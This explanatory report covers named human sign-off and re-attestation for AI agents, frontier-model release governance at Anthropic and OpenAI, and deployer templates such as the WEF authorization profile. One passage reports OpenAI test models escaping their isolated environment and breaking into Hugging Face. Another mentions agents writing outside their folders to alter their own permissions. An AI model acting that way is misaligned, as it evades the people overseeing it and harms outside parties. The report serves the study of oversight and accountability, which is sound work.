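# Named human sign-off for AI agents, and when a change in capability calls for a new one

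## What sign-off and re-attestation mean for an AI agent

A sign-off is a recorded decision by an identified person that a system may go into use within stated limits. The practice is much older than artificial intelligence. Licensed engineers seal drawings before construction begins, and in US federal agencies an official signs for an information system before it goes into operation. Some organisations now do the same for AI agents. An AI agent is an AI model joined to tools, permissions, instructions and memory so that it can produce text and also take actions such as looking up an account, changing a record or sending money. Re-attestation is a new signature that an organisation asks for because the agent has changed or the earlier signature has expired.

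A company that lets an employee spend its money relies on more than software permissions. As Shajari (2026) observes in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, it also relies on supervision, professional obligations and the prospect of losing a job or a reputation. An agent has no job to lose, so part of the reason for wanting a named human signer is to involve someone who has something at stake.

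In an invented example, an online shop uses an AI agent, the refund agent, for customer service. The agent may read customers' support tickets and issue refunds of up to $50, and it passes larger refunds to staff. An outside company builds and hosts the underlying model, so that company is the developer and the shop is the deployer. A named manager at the shop approved the agent before it went live.

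### The six parts of a sign-off

The manager's approval breaks down into six parts.

| Part | What the record should settle | The refund agent (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Signer | Which identified person decides, with the power to refuse | The manager |
| Statement | The exact words above the signature | "This agent may go live, and I accept the remaining risk" |
| Evidence | The tests and documents behind the decision | Results from trial runs on old tickets |
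| Scope | Which version, for which use | This model version, these tools, refunds up to $50 |
| Expiry or trigger | The date, event or change that makes the approval lapse | Twelve months, or an earlier change of a listed kind |
| Consequence | What happens to the signer if the decision was wrong | Anything from a note on file to dismissal |

If a sign-off doesn't state its scope, the named manager's approval covers whatever the agent later becomes. Nobody ever has to review the agent again unless the sign-off also sets an expiry date or names an event that triggers re-attestation.

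Most of these parts appear in *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018), a procedure for federal computer systems from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An "authorizing official" reads the system's plans, assessment reports and known deficiencies, then decides whether the agency can accept the risk that remains after safeguards. The decision document records the terms and conditions, an end date or review schedule, and any events that may prompt an earlier review. If the official refuses and the system is already running, all activity halts.

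In NIST's scheme, a change of official can trigger a new sign-off even if the system hasn't changed. The successor reviews the existing decision and its evidence and, if satisfied, signs a new or updated decision that explicitly accepts the risk, so that the approval rests on the successor's own judgement.

NIST makes the official responsible and accountable, but those terms need to be spelled out. An accountable manager might lose a bonus, a licence, a job or nothing at all. The shop could carefully fill in the rest of its form without stating the consequence.

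### Approval and attestation

An approval is a decision, while an attestation is a signed statement that certain facts are true, for example that the required tests ran on a particular version and passed. At the shop, a test engineer could attest to the results, and the manager could then approve the launch.

An engineer who attests to tests that never ran has made a false statement, which someone can discover by checking the logs. A manager can decide badly even when all the facts are true, for example by accepting an error rate that customers will not tolerate. NIST separates the fact-finding from the decision for more sensitive systems under continuing authorization. People who meet the agency's independence requirements produce and analyse the security information, and the official decides what to do about it.

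The distinction bears on re-attestation because a change may call for new facts without calling for a new decision. After a modest update the engineer might rerun the tests and attest to the results while the manager's approval stands. If the results come back different, the manager has something to decide. (Security engineers also use "attestation" for a cryptographic proof of which software a machine is running. Such a proof can support a person's statement, but it carries nobody's judgement.)

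### Approving a deployment and approving an action

People also approve actions while an agent is running. On the scientific computing platform described in *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a coding agent can show the user a proposed action, such as running a command, and wait for a yes or no that applies only to that action. By default, the agent edits files inside the user's project folders without asking, but it asks before writing elsewhere in the user's home directory or submitting any workflow.

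Somebody also had to choose that default. The platform offers three settings, from an agent that only proposes changes to one that acts with no confirmation, and the choice governs everything the agent does afterwards. Named sign-off concerns deployment approvals like this one. But a careless approval of a single action can also change the terms of the whole deployment. The platform's designers make the agent ask before it writes outside the project folders because such a write could alter the agent's own permission settings.

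The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes several levels of human involvement. A person may approve every action, only the significant steps, or only critical ones, such as a payment above a set amount. At the lowest level, the person only observes. The refund agent's $50 limit is one such threshold. A member of staff decides each case above it, while the manager's single approval is the only human decision for cases below it.

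Action approvals become less effective as their number grows. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a guide for organisations adopting agents, warns that frequent checkpoints can become routine approvals when reviewers have more actions than they can examine. IMDA likewise considers continuous human oversight of every agent workflow impractical at scale. An organisation that drops action approvals therefore relies more on the deployment sign-off, and whoever signs has to anticipate problems that nobody will be watching for later.

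### Capability and authority

An agent's capability is what it is able to do, while its authority is what an organisation has permitted it to do through its tools, data access and spending limits. The refund agent's model may be able to draft a supplier contract, but nobody at the shop has authorised it to send one. The World Economic Forum found, in working groups and interviews with practitioners, that organisations can increasingly describe an agent's capabilities but often lack a consistent way to decide what it may do in a particular workflow. It proposes a written authorization profile for each deployment.

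Usage of "authority" and "capabilities" varies. IMDA groups both under action-space, the range of actions that an agent's tools and permissions allow, and contrasts this with autonomy, the agent's freedom to decide how to reach a goal. Keeping capability and authority separate helps in deciding when to sign again, because either can change without the other. A newer model can raise capability without any change in permissions, and raising an agent's refund limit gives it more authority even if the model is the same.

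How much a gain in capability matters depends on how tightly permissions restrict the agent. If the payment system itself blocks any refund over $50, a more capable model still cannot issue one for $60, though it may get better or worse at deciding who should get $40. But IMDA points out that an agent using a computer with a web browser can take any action a person could take with the same equipment. The written permission is then so broad that the model's ability sets the practical limit, and an upgrade expands what the agent can do without anyone editing a permission.

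An agent's authority can also lose its justification when neither the agent nor its permissions have changed. Shajari gives the example of a trading agent that an organisation has tested and authorised on certain assumptions about market volatility and liquidity. If a severe market disruption breaks those assumptions, the test evidence no longer applies to the conditions in which the agent is trading, even though its model, strategy, tools and credentials are the same.

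### Why one approval does not last

A one-time approval suits a system that doesn't change after sign-off. An agent's model, instructions, memory, tools and permissions can each change independently, and its memory can change just through use. Other companies may also own several of these parts. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of thirty experts, describes single workflows in which different parties manage the model, the retrieval system, the outside tools and the user data.

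The model is the hardest case because the deployer often rents it. Chishti and Oyinloye (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, report that providers update hosted models without announcing a new version, and that these updates can degrade functions or safety constraints the deployer depends on. In their exploratory tests across several model versions, checks aimed at particular risk areas caught regressions that overall scores missed. Deployers can't avoid model changes by refusing to upgrade, because providers retire model versions within twelve to eighteen months of general release, according to *AI Assurance* (2026), a testing strategy for company systems. The provider may therefore retire a model before the date the manager wrote on the sign-off form.

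Ordinary change procedures can miss all this, because they start when someone inside the organisation proposes a change. *Recursive Governance* (2026) stresses that a provider's new release is not an internal change event, and proposes that organisations suspend an affected agent until it passes validation again. New tools can also escape these procedures. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) imagine an agent approved to read a calendar that later gains access to email or payments. The agent can then do more although nobody has deployed new code, and they argue that adding a tool should require reapproval or a new limit on scope.

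NIST has a procedure for systems that one organisation runs and another uses. An official at the customer organisation reviews the provider's evidence and signs an "authorization to use", accepting the risk to the customer's information. This arrangement depends on the customer learning of significant changes, so the customer must make sure that the provider reports them. If the provider updates the model without telling the customer, the authorization stays in place but rests on evidence about a model that is no longer in use.

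### Five changes to the refund agent

Suppose that, in the year after the manager signs, five things happen to the refund agent:

1. The developer releases a newer model, and the shop switches to it.
2. The shop raises the refund limit from $50 to $500.
3. The payment tool begins to accept a new argument, an extra item of information that the agent can send with a request, such as a different account to receive the money.
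4. The shop gives the agent long-term memory, so that it carries notes from one conversation into later ones.
5. Someone rewords the greeting at the start of each chat.

The $500 limit and the greeting are both worth checking, even though the first seems clearly to need a new signature and the second seems clearly exempt. The higher limit removes staff from every refund between $50 and $500, but the original trials may have included refunds of that size. The greeting may be in the same block of instructions that governs refunds, and IMDA advises organisations to manage changes so that small ones do not have outsized effects, particularly in complex systems. The new argument is harder to spot than either of these changes, since the tool's supplier can add it without anyone at the shop making a decision.

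Asking for a signature every time carries risks. Surapani and colleagues warn that too many requests for authorization cause fatigue and lead to broad "remember my approval" grants, while too few let outdated authority persist. NIST expects monitoring to handle most changes and reserves "significant change" for one "likely to substantively affect the security or privacy posture of a system". Someone must still judge which changes are likely to do so. Shajari proposes separating changes that could affect the grounds for an agent's authority from the smaller group that, on re-evaluation, actually alter what it may do, but has tested the scheme only on simulated trading. Jenkins and colleagues report on a workshop that left three research questions open: when a single certification is enough, what evidence would justify a new one, and who may revoke approval in the meantime.

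### Two questions and two expectations

Which capability changes should cancel an approval and require a new one? Does a named person's signature improve the decision, or only determine who is to blame?

People who favour named sign-off expect managers to check an agent more carefully if they will have to answer for it. A manager responsible for a refund agent, for example, would read the test results, notice that nobody tried a forged receipt, and delay the launch until somebody does. Sceptics expect named sign-off to provide someone to blame. In their account, the manager signs because the launch date has arrived, and the agent goes live just as it would have without the signature. After a failure, the investigation stops at the person who signed, who may have had little control over the cause.

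Both expectations start from the problem that, as IMDA notes, accountability is spread across the many actors involved in an agent's life. The World Economic Forum says confidence comes from making risk "assignable and controllable". Assigning a risk to the manager is easy, but the manager can sign without being able to control it. Control also requires the shop to provide what Jenkins and colleagues argue effective oversight needs: the power to intervene, enough access to understand the situation, the authority to act, and procedures for escalating a problem.

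Approval and failure records could help show whether signatures concentrate attention or only allocate blame. If they concentrate attention, some signers should refuse, demand more tests or narrow the agent's scope, and the agents they approve should fail less often than comparable agents without a named signer. If they only allocate blame, approval and failure rates should stay about the same. A high refusal rate alone would be weak evidence of closer attention, because a signer who fears blame might also reject useful agents. The choice of triggers for re-attestation also affects the result, because a manager who has to sign for every reworded greeting will have less attention left for a new model.

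## Who approves frontier models at the companies that build them

Before the online shop's manager can approve a refund agent, someone at the developer has to release the model it runs on. Some developers have published how they decide whether to release frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. These procedures cover catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, while other policies cover lesser harms.

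### Two executives at Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the decision to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The officer is a member of staff in charge of carrying out the policy. Version 3.4 of the policy took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the latest on a policy page updated on 2 December.

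The two executives approve a document called a Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months. It covers every model on public release and some that only staff can use. The procedure has four steps:

1. Anthropic's own experts assess the risks and draft the report.
2. Other staff look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. The company usually asks outsiders it trusts for comments too.
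3. The chief executive and the officer receive the report with the comments. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether any release or development plans that depend on it can go ahead.
4. They send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board of directors and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission.

The critics' comments go to the executives and then to the board. An executive who overrides an objection therefore can't easily claim later not to have seen it. The directors can read the objection too, but only after the decision. A board can always replace a chief executive, but this policy ordinarily gives it no vote on the report.

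Risk Reports come out on a schedule, so Anthropic may release a model between two of them. The officer must separately approve "relevant" development and deployment decisions on the basis of the company's risk assessments. The same officer also decides how to interpret the policy, reviews major contracts against it, and proposes changes to it with the chief executive. The board approves those changes after consulting the Trust. Anthropic has issued five versions of the policy since February 2026. There is no rule for what happens if the two executives disagree.

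The officer's judgement counts for more now than when the first version of the policy created the post in 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version also matched levels of capability to required safeguards and committed the company to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time. In version 3.0, released in February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to meet such a standard whatever its rivals did. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. It had also come to find fixed lists of controls too rigid for future models. Without a fixed list of safeguards to check, the officer now has to judge whether an argument for safety is strong enough.

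### When the board and the Trust must agree

The two executives can decide alone unless marginal risk analysis "plays a major role" in a decision to go ahead, in which case the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report. Suppose a new model could give real help to someone planning a chemical attack, and three rival models on sale can already do the same. If Anthropic argued that its release adds little danger because an attacker could go to a rival, the policy would call that marginal risk analysis. The term does not cover an argument that Anthropic's own safeguards make an attack unlikely.

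This argument warrants a higher standard because every developer can make it about all the others. If they all accept it, the total risk can grow while each company's own share looks small. If Anthropic relies on the argument at all when it considers the industry-wide risk high, it must also publish what it knows about competitors' models and safeguards, and what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation.

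The word "major" is the weak point, because the policy doesn't say who decides whether the argument plays a major role. The officer handles questions of interpretation, and would lose the final say if the answer were yes. The board and the Trust would still see the report and could object to how the executives had classified it, but only after the executives had approved it.

### A chief executive and an advisory group at OpenAI

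OpenAI separates advice from decision more sharply. Its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* sets up a Safety Advisory Group that reviews a model's dangerous capabilities and the safeguards around them. The group can recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose others. "OpenAI Leadership", which the framework defines as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates, makes the final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk.

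The group has no power to block a decision. Leadership can decide without it, and under the framework the group cannot "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms, so it could decline to reappoint an adviser who objects too often. The framework does at least require OpenAI to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary of its recommendations.

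OpenAI's board can reverse a decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can demand information. The committee has gained power since OpenAI wrote the framework. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report critical of OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring, details the concessions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained at the time. The committee now belongs to the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and can require safety measures, including halting a release. On safety questions, directors of the business must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

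| | Who advises | Who decides | Who can stop the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ordinary case | Internal experts and critics | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | No one else has a vote; the board and Trust hear afterwards |
| Anthropic, when comparison with rivals plays a major role | The same | The same two, plus the board and the Trust | The board or the Trust, by withholding approval |
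| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designated person | The board, or the nonprofit's safety committee |

Both companies assign responsibility to an office. At Anthropic, outsiders can tell from the policy which two offices approved a given report. OpenAI's chief executive may hand the decision to someone not named in the framework, so an outsider would need the record of that release to know who made it.

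Google DeepMind relies on committees. Under the February 2025 edition of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, which Google has since revised, a model that reaches a warning threshold needs a response plan, which goes to bodies "such as" the company's AGI Safety Council or its Responsibility and Safety Council for approval. This wording does not specify which council decides or identify an individual, by name or office, who is responsible for the decision.

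### Complaints from inside

Anthropic staff can report suspected breaches of the policy, such as an approval based on an improperly run test, anonymously or under their own names. They can choose who receives the report, and the options include the officer and at least one executive who doesn't report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The policy has no matching rule for complaints about the chief executive, the other approver.

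Anthropic promises to investigate reports promptly, protect the people who make them from retaliation, and update the board every quarter on all reports, including those it could not substantiate. If it confirms a breach that carries a material safety risk, it must tell the board at once, but it doesn't have to tell the public. In February 2026 the company also opened a route for informal questions about possible violations, according to its history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026). That could help an employee who has doubts but isn't ready to accuse anyone. OpenAI's framework lets any employee raise concerns under a separate company policy, but doesn't itself specify who receives a complaint about the chief executive.

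### Whether the approvers can say no

People with authority at both companies have held models back. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed its newest frontier model by six weeks to strengthen its protections against unauthorised hacking, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he could extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, testified at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that the committee had twice formally requested a delay. He said its requests for more data had held up releases on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back.

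So approvers at both companies can hold up a release, at least for weeks at a time. It is much harder to tell how demanding they are. Not For Private Gain points out that the public doesn't know when or why OpenAI's committee used its powers. Two formal delays could reflect close scrutiny or very little, and we can't tell which without knowing how many releases the committee passed unchanged.

Approvers may also have a financial reason to say yes, since an executive who owns shares in a developer can expect to profit from a successful model. Anthropic addresses this mainly through the Trust. When it announced the economist Ben Bernanke's appointment to the Trust in July, Anthropic (2026) described the trustees as independent of management and investors, with no equity in the company. But the Trust has to approve a Risk Report only in exceptional cases. Ordinarily, the trustees read about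 the decision after others have made it.

Anthropic's shares rose on news of the six-week delay (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). One day's share price is weak evidence, and investors may react differently to a year's delay, but the rise counts against the assumption that an executive who holds shares must lose money by refusing to approve a model.

OpenAI's safety committee belongs to the nonprofit, but when Not For Private Gain published its report in September 2026, every nonprofit director except Kolter also sat on the board of the business. Two directors who had recently joined both boards ran companies that were OpenAI customers. The report found no public sign that the committee, made up of part-time board members, had any staff of its own. Without staff, the members would depend on the business to tell them what has gone wrong, and could learn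 of a problem too late to refuse approval.

That same summer, some important decisions came long before any release. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 27 June OpenAI's responders had connected suspicious activity to the test, but had advised that stopping it "was not required". Nobody was seeking approval to launch a product at that point, so even a careful review by the chief executive at release would have come too late for Hugging Face. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the safety committee had heard about the earlier containment failures.

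The approvers also lacked a standard to apply. OpenAI had expected to update its framework before any model reached what it calls Critical capability, the level at which a model creates a new kind of severe threat. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company had paused its largest planned training run of one kind while it strengthened its safeguards and prepared a new version of the framework. By September it had classed its forthcoming model Astra as Critical for cyberattacks but had not published the update. The company had safeguards, including isolated test environments and tighter network access, but whoever approved them had to judge them without criteria fixed in advance, when a release was already planned.

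*OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an OECD incident monitor entry with a machine-written summary, reports that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team that August and gave its duties to other groups. The chief executive kept formal responsibility, but the people who had monitored catastrophic risks moved elsewhere.

### What outsiders see, and when

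Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports with some passages removed, and discloses each removal. At least 200 employees see the full text. Outside reviewers may see it too, but their formal review begins around the time the report goes to the board and the Trust. The reviewers have 30 days to comment publicly. Anthropic hopes the review will eventually be finished before the board and the Trust see the report. Until then, reviewers have little chance of preventing a bad approval, though their public comments could embarrass the company.

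METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, read a private version of the section on automated research in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, along with other company data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July had been low. But it disputed a finding on which future obligations may depend, because METR thought the models might plausibly have crossed an early warning threshold by then. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the review, and METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so.

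Five days later Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the threshold in its policy for AI speeding up AI research. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, according to the company filing quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). According to a document about its newest released model, dated the day before the filing, Anthropic did not consider that model to have met the threshold, but was uncertain.

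The difference affects whether outsiders must review the next approval. Outside review is compulsory if a Risk Report covers a model that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold, or if the report's public version omits so much that readers cannot judge its conclusions. A finding about the company's general progress may not count as one about a particular model. The Trust can avoid this uncertainty because, since April, it has been able to request an outside review whenever it chooses. It also approves the choice of reviewers.

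Amodei has since gone further than the policy requires. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. They could notice a problem while there is still time to change the decision, which a reviewer reading a finished report usually cannot.

OpenAI promises to publish its test results and its reasons for a release decision, redacted where it thinks necessary. The public learned of the safety committee's two formal delays from testimony in a lawsuit.

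### Outside demands for someone to answer

On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It calls for internal controls, an internal safety team, an outside auditor and board oversight. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to set up the teams and hire the auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work a month before they have a common standard.

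The main criticism of the Accord is that its commitments are voluntary and no one enforces them. A company that misses the December date breaks a promise to the White House and may be embarrassed, but the Accord itself carries no fine. Its four elements also assign the work to teams, auditors and boards, so a company could satisfy all of them without any one executive having to vouch for a particular model.

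Penalties under Californian law fall on the company. OpenAI risks them if it breaks its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework makes one company in the OpenAI group responsible for compliance in the United States and another, in Ireland, responsible in Europe. The Irish company's board oversees the risks for EU purposes. For more on who decides about releases, the framework refers readers to the older *Preparedness Framework*.

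Amodei's outline for federal legislation has five headings: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on the speed at which AI improves itself, and the pace of frontier development. None of them covers personal certification by an executive. The main proposals in Congress are the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), published in the newsletter Transformer, reports that all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require official approval before release, so someone who doesn't work for the developer could refuse it. Neither company's procedure ordinarily gives an outsider that power.

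New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025, before later amendments, came closer to requiring a named person. It required a developer's safety protocol to designate senior staff responsible for compliance, but it did not require those staff to sign a statement that the company had complied.

California's Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to send the state's attorney general an annual statement of compliance "signed by the chief technology officer, or a more senior corporate officer". An earlier draft required certification under penalty of perjury, but legislators removed that requirement in August. The final text still required the company to describe how the signing officer had verified compliance, including which materials the officer had reviewed and what testing supported the statement, so an officer who had reviewed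 nothing would have had to disclose that or lie to the attorney general.

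## Who approves an agent at the organisation that uses it

A developer decides whether a model is fit to release, but someone at an online shop has to decide whether to let that model send money to the shop's customers, because the developer doesn't know the shop's refund rules or how much the shop can afford to lose. The most detailed published template for this decision is the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile, which the World Economic Forum and the consulting company Capgemini set out in their May 2026 playbook.

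Each profile covers one agent, or one group of agents working together, in one workflow. If the shop also used its refund agent to pay suppliers, it would need a second profile, because the agent could do much more damage in that workflow.

### A completed profile

The profile has seven sections, A to G. This example shows the sections as the shop completed them for its refund agent, and all the entries and figures are invented for illustration.

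| Section | What it records | The refund agent (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| A. Identity and scope | The agent's job, its limits and its named owner | Handles refund requests but not warranty claims; the customer service manager owns it |
| B. Operating context | Workflow, users, systems, data and countries | Support tickets, order records and the payment system, for customers in one country |
| C. Authority: permitted | What the agent may do alone | Read tickets and orders; refund up to $50 to the card that paid, and up to $2,000 a day in total |
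| C. Authority: conditional | What needs a person's approval | Any refund above $50, or a second refund to the same customer within 30 days |
| C. Authority: prohibited | What the agent may never do | Pay a different account or change a customer's details |
| D. Controls and enforcement | The technical means of keeping the agent within its limits | The payment system rejects requests outside the limits; a switch cuts off the agent's access |
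| E. Evaluation evidence and promotion gates | Tests to pass before launch, and before any increase in authority | The right decision on 97% of 500 old tickets; no refund on any of 300 forged receipts |
| F. Monitoring, incidents and change log | What happens after launch | Daily refund totals, known mistakes and every change of version |
| G. Sign-offs and re-authorization cadence | Who approved the agent, and when they must do so again | The customer service manager and the head of finance risk; review on 1 December 2027, or sooner after a listed change or incident |

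Section C takes the most judgement. The Singaporean agency IMDA describes how Dayos, a company that automates business software, sorted requests to its own IT support agent. Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer checks a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer approves it. The agent is not allowed to handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes.

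By the same criteria, a mistaken $30 refund to the customer's own card is a small loss, so the refund agent can decide alone. A payment to a different account could be theft, and the shop might never recover the money, so the profile prohibits it.

The World Economic Forum also wants a technical control to enforce every limit. Even if the agent has been told never to pay a different account, the payment system itself has to reject any request to do so. The shop added the daily cap because a limit on the size of each refund doesn't limit the number of refunds. Without the cap, a thousand mistaken $50 refunds would cost $50,000 and break no rule. Testing can't rule out such mistakes, because an agent that rejects all 300 forged receipts could still plausibly accept one in a hundred over the long run.

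### Two decisions before launch

The playbook divides the work into three phases. Each ends in a gate, a set of conditions that the team must meet before it moves on.

In the design phase, the team completes sections A to C and plans the controls and tests. The deployment owner, who wants the agent for a particular job, and the accountable risk owner, who accepts the risk, must both approve this draft. In the preparation phase, engineers build the controls and test the agent in a realistic environment that prevents irreversible actions. The same two people then sign section G, and the agent goes live. The monitoring phase lasts as long as the agent does, and the agent keeps its authorization only if the owners carry out the scheduled reviews and sign again when a listed event requires it.

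The owners approve the draft first, so they agree on the pass mark before anyone knows the score. Suppose the refund agent gets 94% of the old tickets right when the profile requires 97%. The manager can't quietly decide that 94% is good enough, because the risk owner has already approved the higher figure. An objection at this stage also wastes less work than one raised after months of engineering.

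Section G records approval from both owners and, where the level of risk requires it, from security or compliance staff. It also sets how often the owners review the agent and which events require new signatures before the next review. The events the playbook lists are changes to the agent's scope, context, tools or authority, incidents, gradual shifts in behaviour, and a new risk rating. The playbook doesn't require exact wording above the signatures or consequences for a signer who decides badly, so the shop has to add both.

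### Why two people sign

The shop's manager first approved the refund agent with one sentence: "This agent may go live, and I accept the remaining risk." The profile splits that approval between two people. The customer service manager, as deployment owner, is responsible for how well the agent does its job. The head of finance risk, as accountable risk owner, decides whether the shop can accept the remaining risk and must approve any later increase in the agent's authority.

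The case for dividing approval is that the two people have different things to lose. If the manager's bonus depends on how quickly customers get an answer, the manager has a reason to raise the refund limit from $50 to $500, since that would shorten the queue at once. Losses from bad refunds might appear in the finance department's accounts months later. The head of finance risk gains nothing from a shorter queue and would have to explain those losses. But a risk owner can also be too cautious and turn down a useful agent, because nobody gets blamed for missed savings.

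The playbook also requires a named operations owner, who supervises the live agent and coordinates the response when something goes wrong. If the refund agent starts paying the same customer repeatedly overnight, this person has to stop it. Before launch, the organisation must show that it can pause the agent, withdraw its access and return the work to its previous process. Many organisations may not be ready to do this. ISACA (2026), a professional association, polled more than 3,400 people working in IT audit, security and related fields and found that 56% didn't know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident, though some of them may have had colleagues who did.

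Having two owners provides less protection than it seems to if the organisation handles the roles carelessly. The playbook lists the deployment owner and the risk owner separately and requires approval from both, but doesn't explicitly require them to be different people. It tells organisations to decide in advance where to send disagreements between the risk owner and the operations owner, but doesn't specify where. If disputes go to a sales director who has already announced the launch, the risk owner can only advise, much like OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group.

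### Singapore's teams and Amazon's tiers

Singapore launched IMDA's framework in January 2026, according to the digital ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

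IMDA's framework assigns responsibilities mostly to groups. Leaders decide what the organisation may use agents for, product teams build and test them, cybersecurity teams set the protections, and users follow the rules. IMDA tells organisations to judge whether the remaining risk is tolerable, but doesn't require a named person to accept that risk. It also lets an organisation link an agent's identity to a department instead of a person.

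Some companies in IMDA's case studies are more specific. At PwC Singapore, a professional services firm, a "use case owner" answers for the responsible use of a system of agents that drafts sections of reports. A technology risk team helps assess the risks and advises on controls. The team resembles the World Economic Forum's risk owner, but the risk owner has to sign, whereas PwC describes the team's role as support and advice.

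At Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, the human resources director approves the payroll agent before each monthly run by issuing it a digital credential. The credential lists the employee records the agent may use and the most it may transfer, and secure hardware blocks any action outside those terms. Each credential covers a single run, so the director's approval expires every month whether or not anything has changed.

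Amazon's cloud computing business varies the approver with the size of the change. AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows* puts changes into three tiers:

- Minor rewording of the agent's instructions needs only automated tests.
- A new tool connection or a restructured set of instructions also needs a colleague's review.
- A different model, more autonomy or a change to the agent's safeguards needs the tests plus approval from a technical lead and the business owner.

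A change that fails the automated tests never reaches a person. At the shop, a reworded greeting that passed would need no signature, while a new model would need two. AWS's list doesn't mention spending limits, so the shop would have to decide for itself that raising the refund limit to $500 belongs in the top tier.

AWS's two senior approvers bring different knowledge, but both may want the change to go ahead, and neither is specifically responsible for deciding whether the organisation can bear the loss. An organisation that adopted these tiers would still need its head of finance risk to approve changes in the top tier.

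AWS agrees with the World Economic Forum on pass criteria. It warns that approvers without an objective standard make inconsistent decisions, so the same agent might pass or fail depending on which manager is on duty. It also plans for approvers who are away, since staff tend to bypass or drop a change that waits for days. Low-risk changes can go through automatically, and riskier ones go to a backup approver. The backup should sign in their own name so that the record shows who made the decision.

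None of the three organisations publishes failure rates for agents approved under its scheme. The World Economic Forum calls its profile "an early contribution" to a future standard. It says the profile is intended to make deployment faster and less risky, but reports no results from organisations that have used it. The case studies in IMDA's framework don't include failure rates either. Dayos, for example, reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees but gives no error rate for its agent.

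### Agents without an owner

A sign-off procedure covers only the agents that someone submits. Employees can now build agents with little or no programming, and the World Economic Forum expects some of these to spread from one person to whole teams. It says an agent like this should get a profile once it interacts with company systems, operates across teams or does anything with serious consequences. The employee who built the agent will usually be the first to know that it has reached that point, but may not want to do the paperwork.

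Unknown agents seem to be common. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a nonprofit that promotes computer security, 82% of organisations had found agents they hadn't known about. Of the 418 respondents, 68% said they had strong visibility into their agents (Salivio, 2026, *Unknown AI agents plague 82% of enterprises, survey finds*). So at least half claimed strong visibility and had also found unknown agents, though some may have found them because they had started looking. Token Security, which sells products for managing agents' identities, commissioned the survey. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on accountability for frontier AI, treats the 82% figure as rough.

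*Who Can Say No?* also points out that an agent keeps running after the person who set it up has moved on, and that it stores the instruction without the purpose behind it. The paper proposes a register of agents. NIST's rule that a new official must review and sign an inherited approval would help, but only if the official knew that the agent existed. Just 21% of respondents to the Token Security survey had a formal process for retiring agents.

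Surveys differ widely on how many agents have a named owner. In a survey of 1,500 IT professionals by Ivanti, which sells IT management software, 85% said that every agent and AI workflow in their IT organisation had a named owner, according to Help Net Security's *Most pros have seen AI hallucinations in IT operations*. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) reports that only 15% of 445 respondents said that more than three-quarters of their agents had a defined owner.

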